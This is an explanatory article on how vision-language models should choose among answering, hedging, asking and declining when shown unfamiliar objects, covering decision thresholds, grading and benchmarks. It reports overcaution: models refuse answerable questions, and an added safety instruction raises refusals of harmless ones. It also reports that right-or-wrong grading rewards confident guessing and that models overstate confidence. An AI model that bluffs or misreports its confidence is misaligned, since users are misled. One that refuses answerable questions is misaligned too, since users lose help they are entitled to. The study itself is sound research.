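# Teaching vision-language models to answer, hedge, ask or decline when they meet unfamiliar objects

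## Unfamiliar objects and the responses open to a model

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text and replies in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and identify objects. An object is unfamiliar to a model if it is clearly visible in the picture but the model cannot reliably name it, or cannot reliably give the relevant facts about it. Saying that a model "knows" an object is shorthand for saying that it gives the right name, and gives it again when the user repeats the question.

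The problem predates current models. Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019) wrote in *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* that nobody could build an agent that knows everything about the visual world, so an agent would have to recognize its limits and query people or databases. Many systems of that time instead answered from patterns in their training data, and some reached fairly high accuracy without using the image.

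A polar planimeter is an instrument with two hinged arms that draughtsmen used to measure the area of a shape by tracing its outline. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of one and asks, "What is this?", but the model cannot identify it.

The model can give a plain answer, which commits to one name without expressing doubt, such as "This is a pantograph, a tool for copying drawings." A plain answer is the most useful reply when it is correct. This one is wrong, but the user cannot tell because a correct answer would have the same tone.

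A model can hedge by giving an answer but marking it as doubtful ("it might be a pantograph"), listing alternatives, or naming a broader category ("some kind of drafting instrument"). The user gets something to search for along with a warning. However, the user may ignore the warning, and a model that also hedges on familiar objects such as hammers and teapots makes its good answers less useful.

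A refusal such as "I don't know what this is" cannot mislead anyone about the object, but the user learns nothing about it. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines even though it could have named the object correctly.

The model can also ask the user what the object is: "I can see two hinged arms, a pointer and a small graduated wheel, but I don't recognise the instrument. What is it?" The description remains correct whatever the object turns out to be, and a user who knows the answer can supply it. But a user who asked because they didn't know gets their own question back. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) built a system that switches between a plain answer, a hedge and a request of this kind.

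The best reply depends on whether the model would name the object correctly. The 27 October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI suggests "I think" or "it might be" when the model has a leading guess and "I don't know" when it has none. The ranking does not cover asking the user a question. Before asking, the model should first look for the answer in the context and outside sources, and should weigh the inconvenience to the user against the consequences of a wrong assumption.

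### How an image becomes a name

LLaVA, an early open model described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has a simple design that shows where names come from. An image encoder, a network already trained on other data, turns regions of the photograph into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training tends to give similar things similar embeddings. The language model has its own embeddings in a different format, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). A projection converts the image features into that format. In LLaVA, the projection is a matrix W that turns the image features Z into H = W·Z, where every item in H has the same length as a word embedding. The language model can then process the picture as if it were extra words next to the question. *StableLLaVA* (2023) notes that LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, which does the same job.

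The language model then writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the words so far; the program picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

P(reply | image, question) = P(token 1 | image, question) × P(token 2 | image, question, token 1) × …

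After "This is a", nearly every sensible continuation is a name, and the probabilities of all continuations must sum to one. If the planimeter's features resemble those of other hinged drawing tools, "pantograph" may get a large share of the probability. Nothing checks whether the object appeared in the training data. The model outputs "I don't know" only if training has made that response likely for this kind of input.

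Training mostly encourages models to name an object rather than hedge, ask or decline. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), LLaVA's developers first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projection on pairs of images and captions, until the language model could reproduce the captions. They then tuned the projection and part of the language model on a large collection of instructions and responses, many of them written by GPT-4. This second stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the model's parameters to make example replies more probable by minimising −log P(reply | image, question). Each example consists of an image, a question and an answer. If almost every question in the collection has an answer, the model learns to respond to "What is this?" with a name.

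Developers often add preference optimisation. Here each example holds two replies to the same prompt, one marked as better, and training widens the gap between them. The usual form in work on refusal is direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the loss

−log σ( β [ log P(better)/P₀(better) − log P(worse)/P₀(worse) ] )

where P₀ is the model before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how heavily a departure from P₀ counts. The loss falls as the model raises the better reply relative to the worse one. A pair that puts "I don't know" above "pantograph" would teach the model to decline on the planimeter. Ordinary preference data can teach the opposite lesson, since human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports.

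Reinforcement learning from a graded reward needs no example replies. The model produces its own replies, a scoring rule gives each a number, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The rule can give partial credit, say half a point for a correct hedge, and can subtract points for a wrong name. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess never scores lower than hedging, asking or declining, and it scores higher when it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the confident error in language models to this kind of scoring and compares the models to students who bluff in exams. It also argues that some errors arise earlier, in initial training. On facts that follow no pattern, the model's error rate after that stage should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in the data.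 For example, if 20% of people's birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Their examples are about text. The figure does not apply directly to a rare instrument that appears in a single training photograph, although the case looks similar. An object's shape gives clues to what it is, whereas a person's name gives no clue to their birthday.

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) hypothesize that the same explanation applies to vision-language models, namely that standard training rewards producing an answer. They asked models questions that the accompanying photographs could not settle, without hinting that the models could decline. Eight open models declined 11.4% of the time on average, and three closed ones 16.3%. When asked to judge, yes or no, whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly said "no" to 78.0% of the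 unanswerable questions and the closed ones to 94.9%. So the models could often recognize unanswerable questions but answered them anyway. However, when asked to judge, the open models also rejected about 23% of the answerable questions, and the closed ones about 32%.

### Four reasons for not answering

He and Chen's photographs lacked the evidence needed to answer the questions, which is different from the planimeter case. Studies often group several such situations as "abstention", although they call for different replies.

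A sharp photograph of the planimeter shows the object clearly, but the model lacks the facts to interpret it. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) singles out this kind of case. A second photograph would not help, but a reference work or a person who recognises the object would.

If the photograph is blurred or cuts off half the instrument, the image is missing evidence, and an expert on drafting tools might also fail to identify the instrument. The model then needs a better picture or another source for the same information. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user sends a blurry picture of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the model to say that it cannot read the label and ask for the medication's name. Replying only "I can't answer that" counts as a violation, and so does identifying the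 pill as ibuprofen.

Sometimes the problem is the question itself. If a user asks "What is that thing?" about a picture of a crowded desk, the model cannot tell which object they mean, but it can resolve this by asking a clarifying question. If the user asks "Where does the battery go?" about this kind of planimeter, which has no battery, the useful reply corrects the false premise.

Lastly, a model may decline a request because it is harmful. This is a safety refusal, and it can happen regardless of how well the model recognizes the object.

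These reasons get mixed up inside models as well as in the literature. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three models harmless questions that the images could not answer, and sorted the refusals by stated reason (lack of evidence, safety, or none). In one condition, they added an instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. This should have changed nothing, since all the questions were harmless, but it raised refusals in the smallest model by as much as 13.2 percentage points. In three of the six comparisons across models and instruction positions, the change was indistinguishable from zero. A refusal therefore does not prove that the model detected a lack of visual evidence, let alone a gap in its own knowledge.

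Most published tests deal with poor images and faulty questions. According to *Dr. No* (2026), UNK-VQA makes questions unanswerable by replacing nouns, altering attributes or pairing a question with the wrong scene. MM-UPD removes the correct option from a multiple-choice list, supplies options that do not fit the question, or asks a question that does not fit the image. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built 2,079 test items, about half of them unanswerable, by masking, cropping or blurring images, inserting contradictions and rewriting questions. MoHoBench, which Suresh and colleagues used, contains questions that depend on missing context, rest on false premises, ask for subjective judgements or describe their target vaguely.

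Results on such tests are only indirect evidence of how models handle unfamiliar objects, because a mismatch between question and picture is present whichever model is tested. He and Chen showed that a small classifier given the question and answer options without the image predicted with 90% accuracy whether an MM-UPD item was answerable. The planimeter example has no such cue. The question is sound and the photograph is sharp, but the model never learned the object's name. Another model may have learned it, so testers have to establish what each model has learned before they can mark any reply as right.

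### Scoring replies

Once that is settled, a reply can fall into one of four outcomes, which Song and colleagues use in their training study:

| | The model answers | The model says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Known object | Known and answered | Known but declined (over-refusal) |
| Unknown object | Unknown but answered wrongly | Unknown and admitted |

A model should name the objects it knows and decline to name those it doesn't, but it can easily improve at one of these while getting worse at the other. Given 100 photographs, 60 of objects it knows and 40 of objects it doesn't, a model that always answers gets 60 right and misnames 40. A model that always declines is right to do so 40 times but withholds 60 correct answers, and it would still get a perfect score on a test of only unknown objects. *VisionTrap* (2025) reports a similar result for LLaVA, which correctly declined 96.7%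 of the unanswerable questions but also labelled almost all the answerable ones unanswerable. A refusal rate therefore means little without the model's coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its accuracy on known objects.

Some replies don't fit clearly in the table. A model can misname an object it usually gets right, and Madhusudhan and colleagues count wrong answers to answerable questions separately, which gives them five outcomes. Hedges are also hard to place. Suresh and colleagues class a hedged answer as an attempted answer, so under their labels "it might be a pantograph" and "this is a pantograph" go in the same cell, though only the first warns the user that the answer may be wrong.

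### Familiarity signals

To choose among the four replies, a system needs some estimate of whether the model knows the object. Any number that serves this purpose is a familiarity signal. One source is the embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and it measures how nearly they point in the same direction: 1 means exactly the same direction, 0 means at right angles. A system can compare the planimeter's embedding with stored embeddings of objects it knows and treat a weak best match as a sign of novelty. The raw numbers need care. In the encoder that Mouchon used, unrelated pairs scored around 0.72, so a value that looks like a strong resemblance meant none.

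Another source is the model's confidence, which can be a percentage written in its output or the probability it assigns to its tokens. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the rate of success, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. A badly calibrated signal can still be useful if it is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose a model's confidence is 95% on every familiar object and 90% on every unfamiliar one, and all its answers about the unfamiliar objects are wrong. The 90% is far too high, but a cut-off at 93% still separates the two groups perfectly.

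AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this ordering. It is the chance that a signal ranks a random unfamiliar item as less familiar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In a small test of eight draws, each with fifteen taught and fifteen untaught concepts, Mouchon measured 0.966 for a separate detector, 0.618 for the confidence that the vision-language model stated in words, and 0.292 for its token probabilities. The last value is far below 0.5 because the token probabilities mostly showed more confidence on the untaught concepts than on the taught ones. Even with a high AUROC, the developer still has to choose a cut-off, and one that catches more unfamiliar objects will usually also wrongly flag more familiar ones as unfamiliar.

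## Theory: when answering, hedging, asking or declining is the best choice

Decision theory offers a way to choose such a cut-off, given a payoff for each outcome and an estimate of p, the probability that the model's best answer is right. The best response is the one with the highest expected value, meaning the highest average payoff over many cases with the same p.

### Chow's reject rule

The rule for choosing between answering and declining comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated reading as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described how the error and rejection rates depend on each other under the best rule.

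Suppose a right answer earns R points, a wrong one loses C, and declining earns D. Answering is worth pR − (1 − p)C on average, so it beats declining when

pR − (1 − p)C > D, which rearranges to p > (C + D) / (R + C)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and declining earns 0, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the probability of being right is above 0.8. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses these values to score systems that answer from retrieved documents. Because the total score is a sum over questions, choosing the better option on each question also gives the best expected total.

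Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state Chow's rule in terms of penalties. The system declines when the expected penalty for its best answer exceeds the penalty for declining. If the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and 0.2 for declining, the system declines when 1 − p > 0.2, so the threshold is again 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the system only needs to determine which side of the threshold p is on, not its exact value, so it answers whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

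### Extending the rule to four responses

A vision-language model can also hedge or ask the user what the object is. The payoffs below are illustrative but follow OpenAI's ranking of outcomes.

| Response | Best answer is right | Best answer is wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | −4 | 5p − 4 |
| Hedge | 0.7 | −1 | 1.7p − 1 |
| Ask | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

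Each expected value is a straight line when plotted against p, and the best response is whichever line is highest. Two crossings matter:

- Hedging beats asking when 1.7p − 1 > 0.3, so when p > 1.3/1.7 ≈ 0.76.
- A plain answer beats hedging when 5p − 4 > 1.7p − 1, so when p > 3/3.3 ≈ 0.91.

The model should therefore ask when p is below 0.76, hedge from 0.76 to 0.91, and give a plain answer above 0.91. Suppose its best guess for the planimeter is "pantograph", with p = 0.5. A plain answer is worth −1.5 on average, a hedge −0.15 and a question 0.3. At p = 0.85, a hedge is worth about 0.45, compared with 0.3 for a question and 0.25 for a plain answer. With only two responses available, the model would have given the plain answer at 0.85. The exact value of p also matters more now, since the model should hedge at 0.88 but give a plain answer at 0.96.

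Declining is never the best choice in this table because asking always earns 0.3 more. But if nobody can supply the answer, asking is no longer an option. Hedging then beats declining when 1.7p − 1 > 0, or when p is above about 0.59. Below that, the model should decline.

The 0.3 for asking is an average over users who know the object's name and users who don't. For example, suppose half of users know the name, a supplied name is worth 0.8, and the interruption subtracts 0.1. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3. If only one user in ten knows the name, asking is worth 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.02, and declining is slightly better.

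Changing the payoffs moves the bands:

| Change | Ask | Hedge | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | below 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.91 | above 0.91 |
| Both kinds of error cost twice as much (−8 and −2) | below 0.85 | 0.85 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| Only plain errors cost twice as much (−8) | below 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.96 | above 0.96 |
| Questions annoy users more (asking earns 0.1) | below 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.91 | above 0.91 |
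| Users welcome questions (asking earns 0.6) | below 0.92 | never | above 0.92 |

Larger penalties for errors make the model more cautious, but the form of caution depends on which errors are penalized more. If the penalty rises only for wrong answers given without a hedge, the model hedges in some cases where it used to answer plainly. If its questions annoy users more, it hedges on weaker guesses instead of asking, but its threshold for answering plainly stays the same.

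Hedging is also useful only if a hedged right answer earns enough. If it earned only 0.2, hedging would beat declining only above p = 0.83. At those probabilities a plain answer would be better still, since it beats declining from p = 0.8, so the model should never hedge.

### Hedging with a broader category

"It might be a pantograph" has the same chance of being right as "this is a pantograph". "It's a drafting instrument" has a higher chance, because more objects fit the description, but the user learns less from it.

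Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, turned this trade-off between accuracy and specificity into an optimisation problem for image classifiers. Their categories form a hierarchy in which a kangaroo is also a mammal, an animal and, at the very top, an "entity". An answer is right if it names the object's own category or any category above it. A right answer earns a reward equal to the information it gives, measured in bits:

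r = log₂(number of specific categories in total) − log₂(number of specific categories that fit the answer)

A wrong answer earns nothing. Calling everything an "entity" is always right, but it also earns nothing. The objective is to

maximise the average reward, subject to accuracy ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate the developer will tolerate.

Their algorithm, DARTS, estimates a probability for every specific category and adds these up to get the probabilities of the broader ones. It then picks the answer with the highest (r + λ)p, where λ is a number that is the same for all images. Subtracting λ from every score leaves the order unchanged and gives

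r·p − λ(1 − p)

This is the expected score when each error subtracts λ points. λ corresponds to C in Chow's rule, and "entity" corresponds to declining. DARTS searches for the λ at which accuracy on held-out images just meets the target.

For example, suppose a system covers 64 bird species. Four of them belong to the genus *Poecile*, which includes the marsh tit and the very similar willow tit, and 16 belong to the tit family. For one photograph, the system gives "marsh tit" a probability of 0.60, the genus 0.85 and the family 0.97. The scores for three values of λ are:

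| Answer | Reward in bits | p | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh tit (species) | 6 | 0.60 | **3.60** | 2.00 | −4.40 |
| *Poecile* (genus) | 4 | 0.85 | 3.40 | **2.80** | 0.40 |
| Tit (family) | 2 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 1.82 | **1.34** |
| Bird (everything) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the penalty λ for a wrong answer increases, the best answer moves from the species to the genus and then to the family. Above λ ≈ 65, the best answer is only "bird". For a clearer photograph with a species probability of 0.98, the species name would still be the best answer at λ = 20, because it scores 5.48 and no genus answer can score above 4.

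Deng and colleagues tested DARTS on 1,000 categories, where an ordinary classifier was right 41.5% of the time. With a target of 90% accuracy, DARTS named a specific category for 28% of the images, an intermediate one for 55%, and "entity" for 17%. The guarantee covers average accuracy over images like those used to set λ, so the chance of error on a particular image can be much higher than 10%. The proof that DARTS finds the best solution also requires the probability estimates to vary smoothly between 0 and 1, without clustering at a few values.

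They also removed five categories, including German shepherd and ambulance, from the training data and the hierarchy, then showed the classifier images of them. An ordinary classifier would get them all wrong because it can only name categories it has learned. DARTS often gave a correct broader category, but this was not guaranteed because its accuracy target applied only to categories it had seen. *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (2019) describes a later method that learns which level to answer at instead of solving an optimisation problem.

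### Risk, coverage and visual questions

DARTS starts from a target accuracy, whereas Chow's rule starts from penalties. Franc and colleagues prove that both starting points lead to the same kind of strategy when the choice is between answering and declining. A developer can set a penalty for declining, maximise coverage under a cap on the error rate, or minimise errors at a fixed coverage. In each case, the best system answers the questions with the lowest expected loss and declines the rest, possibly choosing at random for questions exactly at the cut-off.

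When a model answers some questions and declines the rest, researchers call it selective prediction. They measure it by coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and by risk, the error rate among those answers. To draw a risk-coverage curve, a tester sorts the questions by the model's confidence and lowers the cut-off one question at a time. Suppose a model answers ten questions and, from most to least confident, gets the first four right, the fifth wrong, the next two right and the last three wrong. The risk is zero at 40% coverage, one in seven (14%) at 70%, and 40% at full coverage. A perfect ordering would put all six right answers first and reach 60% coverage without an error.

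Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, drew such curves for four models that answered questions about images by choosing from a fixed set of answers. The most accurate, CLIP-ViL, got about 70% right when it answered every question. When limited to 1% risk, with its own probabilities as the measure of confidence, it could answer only 6.8% of the questions. It could have answered 65.7% if the confidence measure had ranked its answers perfectly by correctness.

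The researchers then trained a small additional network, the Selector, to predict how accurate each answer would be from the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer. This raised coverage at 1% risk to 15.6%. The gain was much smaller at looser limits, with coverage at 20% risk rising from 82.3% to 82.7%. A more accurate model's own probabilities weren't always better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. ViLBERT, another of the four, was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than CLIP-ViL but had slightly higher coverage at 1% risk when both used these probabilities.

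Whitehead and colleagues also scored the models with a version of Chow's payoffs. A right answer earned up to 1 point, depending on how many human annotators had given it, a wholly wrong answer lost c points, and declining earned 0. They chose the cut-off for each c on separate validation data. The table shows the results for CLIP-ViL, with scores in points per 100 questions. The second column gives the threshold from Chow's rule, assuming every right answer earns the full point.

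| Penalty c | Threshold c/(1 + c) | Score if it always answers | Score with the Selector | Coverage with the Selector | Risk with the Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 47.7 | 55.5 | 79.1% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 0.91 | −153.3 | 25.9 | 39.6% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.99 | −2,162.8 | 8.0 | 11.4% | 0.6% |

A model that declined exactly when it was wrong would score 70 at every penalty. At c = 100 the Selector loses most of those points because it has to decline many questions that the model would have answered correctly.

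### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so C and D are both 0 and so is Chow's threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is then never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, used a graded rubric that might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false claims.

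Suppose a model can identify the object in 60 of the earlier 100 photographs, and its guesses about the other 40 are right one time in ten. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses nothing, the model scores 64 by always answering and 60 by declining the 40, so a developer who compares the two scores will prefer the version that always answers. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, that version scores 64 − 3 × 36 = −44 and the version that declines still scores 60.

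Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question, with 1 point for a correct answer, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". An answer that is correct with probability p then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. The preprint gives 2 for t = 0.75, a misprint that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few additional hallucination tests would not outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. They want the target stated because the right level of caution depends on the penalty, and no single model will be best for every penalty unless it is always right.

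One objection is that many false answers are not guesses. *Paper close reading*, a commentary on the proposal, gives the example of a chatbot that makes a sign error while solving a quadratic equation, which is faulty reasoning rather than uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues accept that some errors have other causes, such as a model being poor at counting letters. Their point about grading concerns what a model does when it is unsure, so it offers little help with a model that gives "pantograph" a probability of 0.95. That model would answer even with a target of 0.9.

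*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that a system that never answers could top a leaderboard that penalizes wrong answers. That ranking would be correct if every other system scored below zero, but it would not show what the winner can do. The proposed remedy is to publish the share of questions each system declines, along with a separate score for how well its stated confidence matches its results.

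Models may also fail to act on a stated target, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests this on open models by wording the same rule in several ways. One version deducts 3 points for an error and gives 0 for "I don't know", while another gives 0 for an error and 0.75 for "I don't know". Both set the threshold at 0.75, so a model that chose by expected score would decline the same questions under either. A model can instead be trained with a penalty, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty builds in a fixed threshold. A model trained with a penalty suited to quiz questions would therefore answer questions about medicines too readily.

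Kalai and colleagues support their argument about grading with a proof and a survey of benchmarks. They did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it bluffed less. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, since a model can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question. Their scoring would therefore bring benchmarks in line with Chow's rule for choosing between answering and declining, but it would still give no credit to a model that asked what the planimeter was.

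### Inputs the theory cannot supply

All of these rules take p as given. For an object unlike anything in the training data, p may be badly wrong even if the model is well calibrated overall. Suppose a model assigns p = 0.95 to each of 1,000 photographs, then names all 950 familiar objects correctly and all 50 unfamiliar ones incorrectly. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and under the four-response rule it gives a plain answer every time, earning the expected average of 0.75 points per photograph. If a familiarity signal could identify the 50 unfamiliar objects and the model asked about them instead, the average would rise to 0.965.

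A cut-off that works on familiar data may also fail on new data. Whitehead and colleagues found that a cut-off chosen on one part of their dataset gave close to the intended risk on another part. But *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) reports that such cut-offs do not carry over to data from a different distribution, which is likely to include unfamiliar objects. Scores from a separate detector are not probabilities of being right, so the fixed cut-offs of 0.35 and 0.65 in Mouchon's system can't be compared with 0.76 and 0.91 until someone measures how often the model is right at each score.

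The value of each outcome is uncertain too. Franc and colleagues note that the penalty for declining is hard to set when it is measured in different units from the penalty for an error. Misnaming a tool may waste money, for instance, while asking a question wastes the user's patience. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Blind users, for example, often cannot check an answer against the picture.

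The value of a hedge depends on whether people heed the warning. If they ignore it, a hedged wrong answer does as much harm as a plain one, and the expected value of hedging in the example is 4.7p − 4. The expected value of a plain answer is 5p − 4, which is higher whenever the model has any chance of being right, so hedging would never be the best choice.

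## Benchmark tests of unmodified models

This section covers how often models hedge or decline before anyone trains them to. In the tests closest to the planimeter case, a model is shown a clear picture of one thing and asked to name it.

### Naming objects without a list of options

*On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) tested 13 open models from 2023 and 2024 on images from ten existing datasets, whose subjects included everyday objects, flowers, pets, car models and aircraft variants. The models answered the question "What type of object is in this image?" in their own words.

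Free replies are hard to mark. "Sofa" is right when the label says "couch", and "dog" is true of a pug but tells the user less. The researchers therefore combined two scores. A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, judged whether each reply fitted the label, and a comparison of embeddings measured how close its wording came to the label. Together the two scores sort replies into four groups, although the researchers call their cut-off for closeness arbitrary:

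| | Close to the label | Far from the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged right** | Right and specific: "mobile phone" for a cellphone | Right but generic: "food" for a Caesar salad |
| **Judged wrong** | Wrong but specific: "pasta salad" for a Caesar salad | Wrong and generic: "sofa" for a dalmatian |

On everyday objects and places, Llama accepted 78.7% of the replies from the best model, Qwen2-VL 7B. On cars and aircraft, it accepted 76.7% of the replies from LLaVA-OneVision 7B, but 0.0% of those replies contained the label. A model that always answered "car" or "airplane" would produce this pattern.

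Retreating to a broader category is a sensible hedge when the model is unsure of the exact name, as in the bird example above. But the user can't tell from a bare "car" whether the model failed to identify the make or left it out as unnecessary detail. Changing the prompt gave evidence of both. When the researchers added "Be specific", every model performed worse and gave more wrong answers. Many of the generic replies had therefore come from models that couldn't give the exact name. When the researchers named the subject instead ("What type of flower is in this image?"), an average of 12.5% of generic replies became specific, so in those cases the models could have given a more exact name originally. When told "Be generic", the models replaced many correct exact names with broader ones.

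Some of the errors came from answering about the wrong object rather than from a lack of knowledge. Depending on the model, 30% to 60% of the wrong replies matched something else that a separate image-tagging model detected in the picture. Asking which object the user meant could have prevented those errors.

### Rare entities and the option to decline

Unlike the naming study, *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) scored refusals. It comes from Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, and has 3,500 questions that each pair a picture with one correct name. In an example from Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA*, the question is "What bird is in the picture?" and the answer is "Chestnut Shortwing".

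Ten annotators chose subjects ranging from famous landmarks to obscure species and artefacts. They rejected pictures containing text that gave the answer away, and removed near-duplicates of images in large public training collections. Gemini 3 Pro then checked that each picture was clear enough to answer the question, and annotators who had not seen the answers tried the questions. The team also ran five strong models on the questions, dropped those that all five got right, and removed some of the remaining easy ones. For 28% of the questions in the final set, none of the five had given the right answer. Low accuracy is therefore partly due to the benchmark's design, and the scores don't measure how often a model meets unfamiliar objects in ordinary use.

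OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b graded the replies, and its grades matched those of human graders on 157 of the 160 replies the team checked. The table gives February 2026 results for eight of the 16 models, as percentages of questions. The "wrong" column is what is left after subtracting right answers and refusals.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
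| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4 | 0.6 | 52.0 | 47.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3 | 2.1 | 51.6 | 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8 | 3.4 | 59.8 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 5.4 | 66.6 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 59.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5 | 0.0 | 76.5 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.2 | 9.1 | 68.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 72.0 | 21.8 |

GPT-5.1 declined to answer at the highest rate, and most models declined less than 4% of the time. All 16 models were wrong more often than right when they answered. Kalai and colleagues deduct one point for each wrong answer when the confidence target is 50%. Under that penalty, every model would score below the zero it would get by always declining.

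The ranking of the two GPT-5 models depends on the penalty for wrong answers. GPT-5.2 gave more right answers than GPT-5.1 and also more wrong ones. It leads by 3.5 points if errors carry no penalty, but GPT-5.1 leads once the penalty exceeds about half a point per error. Zhou and colleagues describe GPT-5.1 as answering only when certain, which seems generous because about seven in ten of its answers were wrong.

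The "wrong" column also includes some true replies. The marking rules require the exact name, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise. On questions about nature and culture, models often gave broad answers such as "flower". These would have counted as right but generic in the naming study. Under WorldVQA's rules they are penalized as much as false names, so a developer tuning a model to this test would have no reason to let it answer with a broader category.

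Zhou and colleagues left the category of questions about public figures out of the overall scores because the closed models declined so many of them for privacy and safety reasons.

The team also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, and every model overstated it. The Decoder's *best multimodal models still cant crack 50 percent* reports that Gemini 3 Pro gave a confidence of 95 or more in over 85% of cases. Since it named fewer than half the entities correctly, many of those answers must have been wrong. Kimi K2.5 had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, at 37.9 percentage points. It is Moonshot's own model, as is the one ranked second for accuracy. However, Kimi announced the release of the questions and scoring scripts, so others can repeat the comparison.

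Researchers still use the test. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) uses English questions from it and has GPT-6 Luna mark the replies. GPT-6 Luna is from a newer generation than any GPT model in the table, so the scores above may not reflect how well current models perform.

### Rare for people, unknown to a model

A model may be familiar with an object that few people recognize, and models also fail to recognize some objects that many people know. Llama accepted no replies for six of the nearly 1,200 labels in the naming study. These included the Egyptian mau, a breed of cat, and watercress, which many people could identify in a shop.

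Models also differ in which objects they recognise. In a collection of common objects, more than 70% of the models in that study correctly named the same 71.4% of the pictures. The figure was 1.5% for car models and 0.1% for aircraft variants. Any list of "unknown" objects in these specialised areas would be wrong for some of the models tested on it.

Other tests of visual knowledge have the same problem. *SimpleVQA* (2025) contains 2,025 questions across nine tasks, including identifying objects, reading text and dating events. *VisualSimpleQA* (2025) has 500 questions, each with a score for how widely known the underlying fact is, and 35.2% of them score 0.5 or lower. The score doesn't measure whether a particular model has learned the fact. In many of these tests, a wrong answer can also have more than one cause. If a model gives the wrong founding date for the company behind a logo, it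 may have failed to recognize the logo, or it may have recognized the logo but not learned the date. Zhou and colleagues left out such questions for this reason.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) separates the causes by testing each model individually. The questions concern famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings, and the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Replace the picture with a blank white image and ask the question again, to filter out questions that the model can answer without looking.
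2. Ask the model what the picture shows. If it can't reliably say, the entity counts as unknown for that model.
3. If it can, degrade the picture step by step. Where recognition eventually fails, the researchers have a matching case in which the model knows the entity but the image lacks the evidence.
4. If the model recognizes the entity but still gets the fact wrong, put the entity's name in the question. A right answer now means that the model had the fact but did not retrieve it from the picture. Another wrong answer suggests that it lacks the fact.

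The labels can therefore differ between models, as they should. But researchers have to repeat the check for every new model, which is more work than reusing a fixed answer key.

### Pictures that fit none of the categories

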